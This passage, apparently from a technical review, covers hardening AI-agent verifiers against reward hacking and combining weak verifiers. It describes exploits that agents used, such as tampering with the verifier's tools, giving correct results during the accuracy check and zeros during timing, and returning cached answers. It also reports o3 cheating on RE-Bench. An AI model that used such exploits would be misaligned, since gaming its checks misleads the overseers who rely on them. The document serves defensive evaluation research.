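Separation alone achieved most of the improvement against attackers who could not read the source. It also made attackers with published strategies less successful than those with none, since the strategies depend on tampering with the verifier's tools. But separation did almost nothing against an attacker with the source. The loop then lowered that attacker's success rate by 33 percentage points, to 63.1%. A builder who expects the source to leak, or who trains agents that might infer its contents from many verdicts, should not regard these verifiers as secure.

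Legitimate solving fell by six attempts out of 306, which could be chance. Zeng and colleagues did not check these attempts for exploits, so some of the lost passes may have come from exploits.

The remaining weakness is concentrated in particular tasks. If every attack with access to the source had the same 63.1% chance of success, three attempts would break 95% of the tasks. They broke 71.6%, leaving 29 of the 102 unbroken. However, three failed attempts are only weak evidence that any one task is secure.

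More rounds helped, but mainly against attackers who had the verifier's source. Their success rate was 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five and 63.1% after fifteen. Without hints, the rate was 18.3%, 13.1% and 12.1%. A builder whose agents cannot see the verifier could probably stop after five rounds, but the success rate for attackers with the source was still falling when the experiment ended.

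GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. After hardening, both succeeded on about 8% of attempts without hints. With the source, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 49.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 40.2%. The weaker model could prepare a verifier for these attackers largely because it had information they lacked. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with a hacker that could not read the source, Opus 5's success rate without hints was 25.8% instead of 12.1%. The experiment compares only models that exist today, so it can't show how the verifiers would fare against a much larger capability gap.

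The method was less successful on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. On 155 of them, Opus 5's exploit success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1% without hints, and from 98.9% to 74.2% with the source. The legitimate solve rate also fell more, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Builders often train agents on tasks like these, so the remaining exploits and extra false rejections would affect what the agents learn.

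For some tasks, the fixer can't repair a verifier that inspects only the final state. Zhong and colleagues mention a task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the container where the task runs, the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion, so the verifier can't detect whether the agent overwrote the file first.

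### One repair or many

Collecting many exploits first and repairing the verifier once takes less compute. Zeng and colleagues tested this by gathering up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task and giving them all to the fixer. They ran the single repair with and without the three gates, again with Opus 5 as the attacker.

| Repair | Legitimate solving | Attack without hints | Attack with the source |
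|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with gates | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without gates | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Full loop, with gates | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Full loop, without gates | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Without gates, a repair scores better on every attack measure, partly because the verifier rejects more of both attacks and legitimate work. A builder who tracked only attack success would choose the ungated loop, which rejects a fifth of the legitimate work the original verifier accepted. Zeng and colleagues compare their loop with the 72.5% from the ungated single repair. The gated single repair is a fairer comparison because it preserves legitimate solving about as well as the loop does. The loop's advantage over the gated repair is 20 points, instead of 9 over the ungated one.

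The loop cost about $1.45 per task in model fees and the single repair cost $0.24, so part of the loop's advantage may come from spending six times as much. The extra cost hardly matters for a benchmark of a hundred tasks, but it could for a training set of a hundred thousand.

Removing one gate at a time did much less harm than removing all three, which cut legitimate solving to 71.2%. Legitimate solving fell to 87.6% without the replay and stayed above 91% when either of the other gates was removed, so the gates seem largely redundant with one another. When the fresh solver was removed, legitimate solving was unchanged but attacks with the source rose to 73.2%. The gate's purpose gives no reason to expect that rise, and it may be chance, since each version of the loop seems to have had only one hardening run.

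Rajan's results suggest that the gates should run the new tests rather than rely on an LLM judge. An LLM judge reported that new tests had fully repaired seven of eight hackable SWE-bench tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one task was repaired. Some of the new tests failed on the reference fix, which replay would catch. In later runs, others passed on both the reference fix and the exploit, so they didn't block the exploit. Any repair should include running the old exploit against the new verifier, which catches this second problem and takes one extra command.

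A corruption test like Scale AI's can also find some faults that attacks miss. Rajan ran one on the verifiers of 40 scientific tasks, altering correct outputs by, for example, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. An attacking agent had finished four of these tasks and scored nothing on them. An attacker looks for a shortcut, so it can miss the overly loose tolerances and unchecked fields that damaged outputs reveal.

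### KernelBench

In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The verifier checks that a program gives the right numbers and measures how much faster it runs than a reference. KernelBench is easier to harden than Terminal Bench in several ways. One is that the 100 tasks Zhong and colleagues hardened all use the same verifier, so a repair found on one task can protect the others. The final verifier for the task they examined contained repairs from work on 13 other tasks and none from work on that task.

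Before hardening, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 62% of 133 attacks based on published exploits and 76% of 49 attacks without hints. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% of its attacks without hints. After hardening, none of these attacks worked. The researchers rescored the original submissions rather than running new attacks on the hardened verifier. This is reasonable for attackers who get no feedback, but it does not test an agent that can learn from the verifier's verdicts.

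To save money, the loop in the same experiment checked each patch only against the reference solution, without running a real solver. The reference solution never uses the standard method for submitting custom code, which the task's instructions demonstrate, so the check didn't detect that the fixer had blocked it. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every legitimate solution from both models. The researchers then showed the fixer one rejected solution and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The legitimate solve rate returned to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and the attacks still failed. The fall from 62% to zero therefore depends on a repair made after the loop had finished.

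In October, Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 KernelBench tasks with separation, a fresh solver and timing by an outside process. Without hints, Opus 5's rate of successful exploits fell from 93.1% to 3.1% after separation and to zero after the hardening loop. When it had the verifier's source code, it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts, compared with 63.1% on Terminal Bench. KernelBench is therefore easier to defend than Terminal Bench only when attackers can't read the verifier.

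This is probably because the verifier has to run the agent's program to time it, so it can never fully isolate itself from the agent's code. One task asked for a faster way to average a large table of numbers. After the fixer had blocked several attempts to tamper with the reference, the hacker wrote a program that gave correct results during the accuracy check and zeros during the timing. The fixer then checked every timed result. Because each timed run used the same input, the hacker switched to computing the answer once and returning the stored copy. The fixer then supplied a new input for every run, and the next three attacks failed.

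### One audit with two totals

The two papers on the loop seem to describe the same audit of terminal tasks. Both report that the same three models produced 4,848 attack runs that passed a verifier and 3,632 confirmed exploits, but the papers differ on other totals.

| | June paper | October paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks audited | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Hackable tasks | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| Hackable tasks from SETA | 238 | 238 |
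| Hackable tasks from the Terminal Bench family | 85 | 171 |
| Hackable tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |

The June and October papers report different numbers of audited tasks because the June paper counts 108 tasks twice and the October paper counts them once. Bercovich and colleagues explain that these tasks are shared between some of the source benchmarks.

Bercovich and colleagues report 331 hackable tasks, while the other paper reports more from the same 3,632 exploits. All of the increase comes from the Terminal Bench family, where the count doubled. Double counting can't be the cause, because Bercovich and colleagues list only 107 hackable tasks in that family even with the shared tasks counted twice. A looser standard for what makes a task hackable might account for the difference, but neither paper mentions a change. Until someone explains it, the safest statement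 is that blind attackers could exploit at least 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, and perhaps more than half. The maintainers have since revised 28 of the 89 in version 2.1, so neither count describes the current benchmark.

### What exploits do to a measurement

A benchmark with hackable tasks does not necessarily have inflated scores. Rajan collected results from 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that their solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap reflects tasks that are easier to pass, and only a modest part seems to come from weak tests. The hackable tasks were nearly all of the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass in any way, honest or not, and comparing all the tasks it could pass with the rest gave a similar gap of 27.1 points.

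To measure the inflation directly, an evaluator has to identify the runs that used exploits and decide how to count them. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 through exploits and fails 30. Its score is 70% if the exploits count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% (50 of 80) if those runs are discarded. Counting exploits as failures measures the share of tasks the agent actually completed, while discarding them estimates the share it could complete if it stopped cheating. That estimate assumes the agent cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, which is doubtful.

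How evaluators score runs that used exploits matters more as exploits become more common. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that o3 used exploits in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The scoring choice matters most for METR's headline measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A few extra successes on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

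## Combining several weak verifiers

A builder who can't make one verifier strong enough can combine the verdicts of several. How much this helps depends mainly on how often the verifiers are wrong about the same outputs.

### Voting

Suppose three verifiers each accept 80% of correct login patches and 20% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. All three accept a correct patch 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two accept it 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time. A majority vote therefore accepts 89.6% of correct patches and, by the same calculation, 10.4% of wrong ones.

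| Rule | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | TPR/FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.60 |
| At least one of three accepts | 99.2% | 48.8% | 2 | 0.50 |
| A majority accepts | 89.6% | 10.4% | 8.6 | 0.79 |
| All three accept | 51.2% | 0.8% | 64 | 0.50 |

A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than any single verifier and has the highest J, so it is a sensible first choice for training. Requiring unanimity gives by far the highest ratio of TPR to FPR, which matters more when an agent retries until a patch passes. If the agent is right on one attempt in a hundred, 39% of the patches that pass all three verifiers are correct, compared with 8% of those that pass a majority. But unanimity rejects nearly half of all correct patches, so the agent needs more attempts.

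These figures get much worse if the verifiers share their mistakes. Suppose that half the time all three return a single shared verdict, and the rest of the time their verdicts are independent. Each verifier is as accurate as before, but requiring all three to approve now lets through 10.4% of wrong patches instead of 0.8%. Even a hundred such verifiers would unanimously accept at least 10% of wrong patches, because the shared verdicts alone account for that many.

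An exploit that fools all three verifiers defeats every voting rule. If it fools only one and the other two remain independent, a unanimous rule accepts 4% of the wrong patches that use it, while a majority rule accepts 36%. The majority rule is then worse than a single verifier that the exploit doesn't fool, which would accept 20%.

### Weighting the votes

Equal votes waste information when some verifiers are much better than others. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, present Weaver, a system that weights verifiers by their estimated accuracy. It turns each verifier's score into a vote, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the output is correct, given all the votes:

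P(correct | votes) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Here π is the share of the agent's outputs that are correct, a is the chance of getting exactly these votes on a correct output, and b is the chance of getting them on a wrong one. If the verifiers' errors are independent, a and b are each the product of the individual verifiers' chances of giving the votes they gave.

Suppose 30% of outputs are correct. Verifier X accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, while Y and Z each accept 60% and 40%. X accepts an output that Y and Z reject. Then

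a = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

b = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

and the probability that the output is correct is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0252) = 0.63. A rule that accepts whatever is more likely right than wrong accepts this output, although a majority rejects it. If the votes are reversed, the probability is only 10%, and the weighted rule rejects an output that the majority accepts.

In this example, the weighted rule always gives the same verdict as X, because the combined weight of Y and Z is less than X's. Their votes still help in choosing among several attempts. If X accepts ten patches, each patch that Y and Z also accept has a 90% chance of being correct, compared with 63% for each patch that both reject.

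### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The formula needs each verifier's error rates, which normally take many labelled outputs to measure. Weaver estimates them from how often pairs of verifiers agree. Good verifiers agree with one another because they all track whether the output is correct. If the errors of verifiers i and j are independent, Weaver's equations imply that

P(both accept) − P(i accepts) · P(j accepts) = π(1 − π) · Jᵢ · Jⱼ

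A builder can calculate the left side from the votes alone. In the example, X and Y accept the same output 3.36 percentage points more often than they would if their votes were unrelated. The figure is also 3.36 points for X and Z, and 0.84 points for Y and Z. Dividing by π(1 − π), which is 0.21, gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 for the three products of J values. X's J squared is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so its J is 0.8. X accepts 34% of all outputs, and only a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% fit both that rate and a J of 0.8. With more than three verifiers, there are more equations than unknowns, so Weaver searches for the error rates that best fit all the pairs.

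The method works only if most of the verifiers are better than chance, because J values of −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2 would produce exactly the same agreement. Shared errors can also make verifiers appear more accurate than they are. Suppose Z copies Y's vote a quarter of the time. Neither becomes more accurate, but they agree more often, and the calculation now gives a J of 0.57 for both Y and Z and only 0.28 for X. The output that only X accepted then appears to have a 3% chance of being correct, when the true figure is 67%. One such pair would distort the estimates less in a large pool, but a large group with the same bias could still distort them.

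### Weaver's design and results

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one using 33 reward models and LLM judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver works as follows:

1. Rescale each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1 and turn them into votes with a threshold.
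2. Drop verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything. If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, Weaver drops any verifier whose acceptance rate is outside that range.
3. Estimate the error rates of the remaining verifiers from their agreement.
4. Submit the answer with the highest probability of being correct.

Weaver still needs some labels. It uses correct answers to about 1% of the questions, or five to ten in all, to estimate π and set the threshold. The team also excluded reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. The paper's tables are inconsistent on how many labels are enough. With 1% labelled, average accuracy is 84.5% in one table and 87.5% in another.

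In a separate test, dropping verifiers raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. Skipping this step may therefore do no harm on easy tasks but greatly reduce accuracy on difficult ones.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Submit the first answer | 68.4% |
| Submit the most common answer | 72.2% |
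| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver does much better than the practical alternatives, but the table exaggerates the value of weighting. The second row is what Saad-Falcon and colleagues call majority voting. It counts the generator's answers and uses no verifiers, so Weaver's lead of 15.5 points includes the whole benefit of having verifiers. The ten reward models in the third row came from a public ranking and were not the same set that Weaver used. When plain averaging and Weaver combined the same verifiers, Weaver's advantage was between 2.4 and 10.1 points. Choosing the members well therefore probably accounts for much of the 18.6-point gap in the table. (The paper's introduction gives leads of 13.5 and 17.1 points, which don't match its own table.)

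Another comparison tests whether combining several verifiers works better than using the best one alone. The team used the correct answers to identify the best reward models, which a builder without labeled answers can't do.

| Verifier | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward model | 94.4% | 58.4% | 81.8% |
| The same model, scored with five prompts | 93.2% | 55.3% | 82.5% |
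| Five most accurate reward models | 95.4% | 64.1% | 87.3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 90.2% |

Weaver clearly beats the best reward model on two benchmarks and is slightly worse on MATH500. Using five models helped on all three benchmarks, while running one model with five prompts made little difference or made results worse, probably because a model makes much the same mistakes whatever the wording of the prompt.

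With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer and 97.4% for a perfect verifier. The 97.4% is inflated because most of the questions are multiple choice, so a hundred attempts will often include a lucky guess. Even so, the small verifiers missed far more correct answers than the large ones did.

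A builder with plenty of labels should fit the weights directly and keep the original scores rather than reduce them to votes. On GPQA, a standard statistical model fitted to the labelled scores reached 78.1%, compared with 74.3% with votes. But weights fitted this way to 1% of the data reached only 55.9%, so Weaver is most useful when labels are scarce.

All these results concern choosing among answers to the same question. A builder who wants to block every patch with less than a 90% probability of being correct should first check the probabilities against labelled outputs. If the verifiers make the same mistakes, the formula counts the same evidence more than once, and its probabilities are too extreme.

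### A small model that imitates the group

Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from the question and answer alone. This model keeps 98.7% of Weaver's full accuracy according to the abstract, 98.7% of the accuracy gains according to the introduction, and 98.2% of the performance according to a later section. Keeping 98% of the full accuracy would be a much weaker result than keeping 98% of the gains, because submitting the first answer already achieves 78% of Weaver's accuracy.

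The compute savings are also unclear. The paper claims 99.97%, but it also reports that checking 100 answers takes 35.35 exaFLOPs with Weaver and 1.01 with the small model, which is a saving of 97%. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations.) The lower figure may include the compute used to write the answers. Either saving would make the small model very attractive for tasks like those it was trained on. The team trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so the results don't show that it works on a new kind of task. An attacker would also have only a single small model to fool instead of a varied group.

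### Nine judges, about two votes

Weaver's method assumes that verifiers' errors are independent once the correct verdict is known. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far from independent the errors of nine LLM judges were. The judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

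The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The effective number of votes follows the same formula as the effective sample size for repeated attempts:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

As a panel grows, this number approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with the same average correlation would count as fewer than three independent ones. The next table shows the accuracy of the best judge and the panel on four datasets, with Kohli's prediction for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. RewardBench asks which of two responses is better.

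| Dataset | Best judge | Panel majority | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel was practically no better than its best member, and on three datasets it was worse. Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

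Kohli identified the best judge with hindsight. On MNLI, the panel still beat the average judge, which was right 67.5% of the time, so a panel is a reasonable choice for a builder who has no labels. A builder with a few hundred labels might do better by finding the best judge and using it alone, at a ninth of the cost.

Some of the "wrong" verdicts are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of about 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But human disagreement doesn't explain the main result, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a vote. The evidence is less direct for agents' work, since in all four tasks the judges either give a short classification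 or choose between two responses.

Weighting the votes hardly helped. When Kohli weighted judges by their measured accuracy, MNLI accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid-Skene, a 1979 method that infers error rates from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. The best stable result on any dataset closed 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction.

Weaver may have gained more from weighting because its verifiers differed more in accuracy. The accuracies of its larger verifiers spanned about 29 points on average, while those of Kohli's judges on MNLI were within 7.4 points of one another. When verifiers are about equally accurate, weighting them by accuracy gives each one nearly the same vote.

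### Correcting for a shared cause

The effective number of votes describes an equal-weight average, and other combinations can do better, so it doesn't establish Kohli's conclusion that the problem lies in the judges and no method of combining them can solve it. For example, if one judge's scores reflect both quality and a preference for length, and another's reflect almost only length, their errors are correlated. But subtracting some of the second score from the first measures quality better than either score alone.

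Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply this idea without knowing in advance what the shared cause is. Two of them also worked on Weaver. CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, Θ, which shows how strongly each pair of judges is linked once the other judges are taken into account. It then splits this matrix into two parts:

Θ = S − L

S is mostly zeros, and its nonzero entries represent direct links between particular pairs of judges. L contains the broad patterns that a few hidden factors would produce across many judges. One of those factors should be quality, and the others are shared causes of error, such as length or style.

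The simpler version, CARE-SVD, takes the strongest factor in L as quality and weights the judges accordingly. CARE-Tensor uses S to sort the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them. It uses patterns across the groups to estimate the scores judges give to good and bad outputs, with and without the shared cause. It then applies Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an output is good.

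Both versions of CARE have to identify quality without labels, and by default they assume that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If most judges respond more to length than to quality, CARE can treat length as quality. A small set of human ratings can show which factor is quality.

The team tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) on 12 datasets. In the headline result, CARE reduced error by 26.8% compared with majority voting on a dataset of scored answers. On the same dataset, it reduced error by 9% compared with plain averaging. Across the six scoring datasets, CARE-SVD's error was 3% to 25% lower than the best alternative's.

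In the other six datasets, judges classified text or chose between responses. CARE-SVD did worse than majority voting on three of these datasets, while CARE-Tensor beat majority voting on all six, by 3 to 21 percentage points. CARE-Tensor is therefore the safer choice for these kinds of decisions.

These gains are larger than those Kohli found for other methods. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit, because judges from the same company are only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones. This isn't convincing, because a cause such as length can affect judges from every company. Kohli also didn't run CARE, whose judges were small models that gave graded scores. These contain more information about shared causes than the single labels that Kohli collected from frontier models.

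The two results are probably compatible. Correction can help when a shared cause affects some judges more than others, because the differences reveal it, but not when every judge makes the same mistake with the same confidence. On MNLI, at least one judge was right on about four-fifths of the items that the panel got wrong, so a better method might get some of them right. But with nine judges and three possible labels, at least one judge will often be right by luck.

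### Accuracy is not resistance

All the results so far come from outputs that nobody had optimised against the combined verifier. An agent trained against it can learn to make a mistake that most of the individual verifiers accept, even if such mistakes were rare at the start.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues provide some evidence on deliberate attacks. They submitted six kinds of response that contained no answer, like those that fooled single judges. Majority voting among the judges accepted 44% to 67% of them, depending on the kind. CARE-Tensor accepted none of two kinds but 37% to 50% of the other four, so an attacker who picked the most effective kind would still succeed half the time. The comparison covers only wrong responses, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers each method rejected. It also used fixed responses. If an agent learned a writing style that raised every judge's score,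 that style could become the strongest shared factor, which CARE would treat as quality.

Researchers were already studying groups of reward models as a defence against reward hacking in 2023. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) states its conclusion in its title. How well a group resists hacking depends partly on how its scores are combined. If an exploit raises one of five reward models' scores by 10 points and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by 2, which may be enough for an agent to learn the exploit. Taking the lowest score gives no reward for fooling one model, just as requiring a unanimous vote does. But it makes the group as strict as whichever model scores each output lowest, and it still fails when all five share the weakness.

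Another option is to penalise outputs on which the verifiers disagree. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which most such outputs were wrong, which supports the idea. But in the simulation by Bukharin and colleagues, disagreement was almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary outputs, so the penalty could fall on many good ones.

None of the experiments on Weaver, Kohli's panel or CARE used the combined verdict to train an agent. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies for verifier errors against only one kind of error. A builder can reasonably expect a good combination to choose better answers, but won't know whether it resists exploitation during training until a training run has tested it.

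### Choosing members that fail differently

Using models from different companies did little to make the judges' errors more varied in Kohli's data. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.16. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

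Changing the prompt or temperature made almost no difference, and having the judges reason before answering made their errors slightly more correlated. Choosing judges by their measured correlation worked better. The most varied group of five had 2.17 effective votes, practically the same as all nine. The estimates became stable with about 200 to 300 labelled items, so it is practical for a builder to measure this.

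When choosing a second verifier to block bad work, the overlap in false acceptances is more useful to know than the correlation over all errors. Suppose a test suite accepts 5% of wrong patches, and patches must also pass a second check. An LLM judge accepts 10% of all wrong patches but 60% of those that pass the tests. A set of security rules accepts 25% of all wrong patches but only 20% of those that pass the tests. Adding the judge reduces false acceptances from 5% to 3%, while adding the rules reduces them to 1%. The rules are the better second check, even though they accept more wrong patches on their own, unless they reject too many correct ones.

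Verifiers are more likely to fail differently if they use different evidence. For the login patch, three judges that all read the agent's summary can all accept the same false claim. A better group might contain a test suite, a query to the security log, and a judge that reads the code but not the summary. Earlier evidence on training data also supports using different kinds of verifiers, since LLM judges and structured tests that were about equally useful shared only about a third of their selections. Zhao, Shin and colleagues also added small scoring programs to a group of LLM judges. CARE's error was lowest after adding eight of the 30 programs, which the team selected with labelled data, so adding more verifiers did not always help.

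People may add more independence than another model does. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine judges do. The estimate is rough because it comes from pooled labels and doesn't track individual annotators.

The builder can test for shared exploits by attacking each verifier in the group separately and submitting every successful attack to the others. If most attacks on one judge also fool the rest, adding more judges of that kind will do little to protect a training run, even if their errors on ordinary outputs look independent. It also helps to keep one good verifier out of the group and use it only to check outputs during training. If the group's reward rises while that verifier's verdicts become less favorable, the agent may have found an exploit that the group's members share.

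## Deciding when to pay for a stronger check

A builder's best verifier often takes too much time or money to run on every output. A maintainer can review one login patch carefully, but not a thousand. The builder therefore has to decide which outputs get that verifier and which need only a quicker or cheaper one.

### Two thresholds

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider a weak verifier that scores each output from 0 to 1, and a strong one, such as a person, whose verdict counts as correct. They prove that if the scores are calibrated, the best rule needs only two thresholds. The system rejects outputs that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

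Scores are calibrated if they are accurate probabilities, so that 90% of the outputs scoring 0.9 are correct. Suppose a strong check costs 1, a false acceptance costs a, and a false rejection costs b. For an output with score w, accepting costs a(1 − w) on average, rejecting costs bw on average, and checking costs 1. Rejecting is therefore cheaper than checking when w is below 1/b, and accepting is cheaper than checking when w is above 1 − 1/a.

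Suppose a maintainer's review costs $20, a bad patch in the product costs $500, and losing a good patch costs $200. Then a is 25, b is 10, and the thresholds are 0.96 and 0.1. If each mistake cost only $30, the lower threshold would be above the upper one, and no patch would be worth reviewing. The thresholds can also differ between tasks. If a bad change to the login code costs $10,000, the upper threshold for that code rises to 0.998.

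Without calibration, these thresholds can be badly wrong. If only 90% of the patches that score above 0.96 are correct, each acceptance costs $50 on average, and a $20 review would have been cheaper. Calibration alone isn't enough, because the scores also have to be near 0 or 1 most of the time, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. If 30% of patches are correct, a verifier that scores every patch 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but every patch still goes to the maintainer.

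### What the rule saves

Suppose the builder runs a trial in which 1,000 patches get both checks, with these results:

| Cheap score | Patches | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: reject | 600 | 12 | 588 |
| Middle: send to the maintainer | 150 | 43 | 107 |
| High: accept | 250 | 245 | 5 |

Kiyani and colleagues evaluate such a rule with three measures: the share of wrong outputs that the system accepts without a strong check (here 5 of 700, or 0.7%), the share of correct outputs that it rejects without one (12 of 300, or 4%), and the share of all outputs that get one (15%). If the maintainer is always right, the system makes 17 errors and takes 15% of the work of reviewing everything, plus the work of running the weaker check.

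The reviews prevent many errors because they go to the middle group, where the doubtful patches are. Rejecting that group without review would lose 43 good patches, so each error prevented takes about 3.5 reviews. Reviewing the accepted or the rejected patches would take 50 reviews per error prevented. At the prices above, reviewing the accepted patches would cost twice as much as it saved, and reviewing the rejected patches would cost five times as much as it saved.

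A maintainer who is wrong on 5% of patches would add seven or eight errors to the 17. Reviewing all 1,000 patches would produce about 50 errors, so the selective rule would be more accurate as well as cheaper. This assumes that the maintainer is wrong as often on obvious patches as on doubtful ones, which is probably too pessimistic.

### Adjusting the thresholds

Few real verifiers are well calibrated, and the agent may change. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as the system runs. The builder sets a target α for the share of wrong outputs that get accepted and a target β for the share of correct outputs that get rejected. The algorithm then works as follows:

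1. Send every output that scores between the thresholds to the strong verifier.
2. Accept outputs above the upper threshold and reject those below the lower one, but send a small random share of both to the strong verifier anyway.
3. Whenever the strong verifier finds that an output is wrong, raise the upper threshold if the output scored above it, and otherwise lower the threshold slightly.
4. Whenever the strong verifier finds that an output is correct, lower the lower threshold if the output scored below it, and otherwise raise the threshold slightly.

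For a wrong output, the upper threshold T changes by

(η/q) · (1 − α) if the score was above T, and −(η/q) · α otherwise

Here η is the step size and q is the probability that this output gets a strong check, which is 1 in the middle region. With η = 0.01, α = 5% and audits of 10% of acceptances, an audit that finds a wrong acceptance raises the threshold by 0.095, while a wrong output in the middle region lowers it by 0.0005. Dividing by q makes each audited output also count for the nine similar outputs that nobody checked. The threshold settles where about 5% of wrong outputs score above it.

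Kiyani and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the tasks, the agent or the cheap verifier. After N wrong outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share accepted without a strong check is at most α plus

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

where q is now the lowest audit probability. The same bound applies to false rejections, with β in place of α and N counting correct outputs. With the settings above and 95% confidence, the extra term is 43 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and 3 points after 100,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a small system.

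The measured error rates were much closer to the targets. With both targets at 5%, the error rates ranged from 4.3% to 5.4% on mathematics problems and small Sudoku puzzles. However, the step sizes and starting thresholds differed between experiments, and a builder would have to choose them in advance.

In the Sudoku experiment, GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, another language model scored each move, and the strong verifier compared the move with the solution.

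| Rule | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong verifier only | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The first 1.24 checks per puzzle gained 5.4 points, while the last 2.45 gained only 1.1. The reduction in strong checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. The weak check's scores separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly on those problems.

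The easy mathematics problems show why adjustable thresholds are useful. The weaker check's scores had an average squared error of 0.089, whereas scoring every answer 0.92, the share that were correct, would have given a lower error of 0.072. The scores were therefore poor estimates of the probability that an answer was correct, but they ranked answers well, and the algorithm relies mainly on the ranking.

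The error targets apply only to the average over all outputs, so the system can meet them and still accept nearly every wrong output of one rare type. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because the rule uses only the score. A builder who knows some tasks are dangerous should send them all to the strong verifier or give them their own thresholds.

### Attackers who score high

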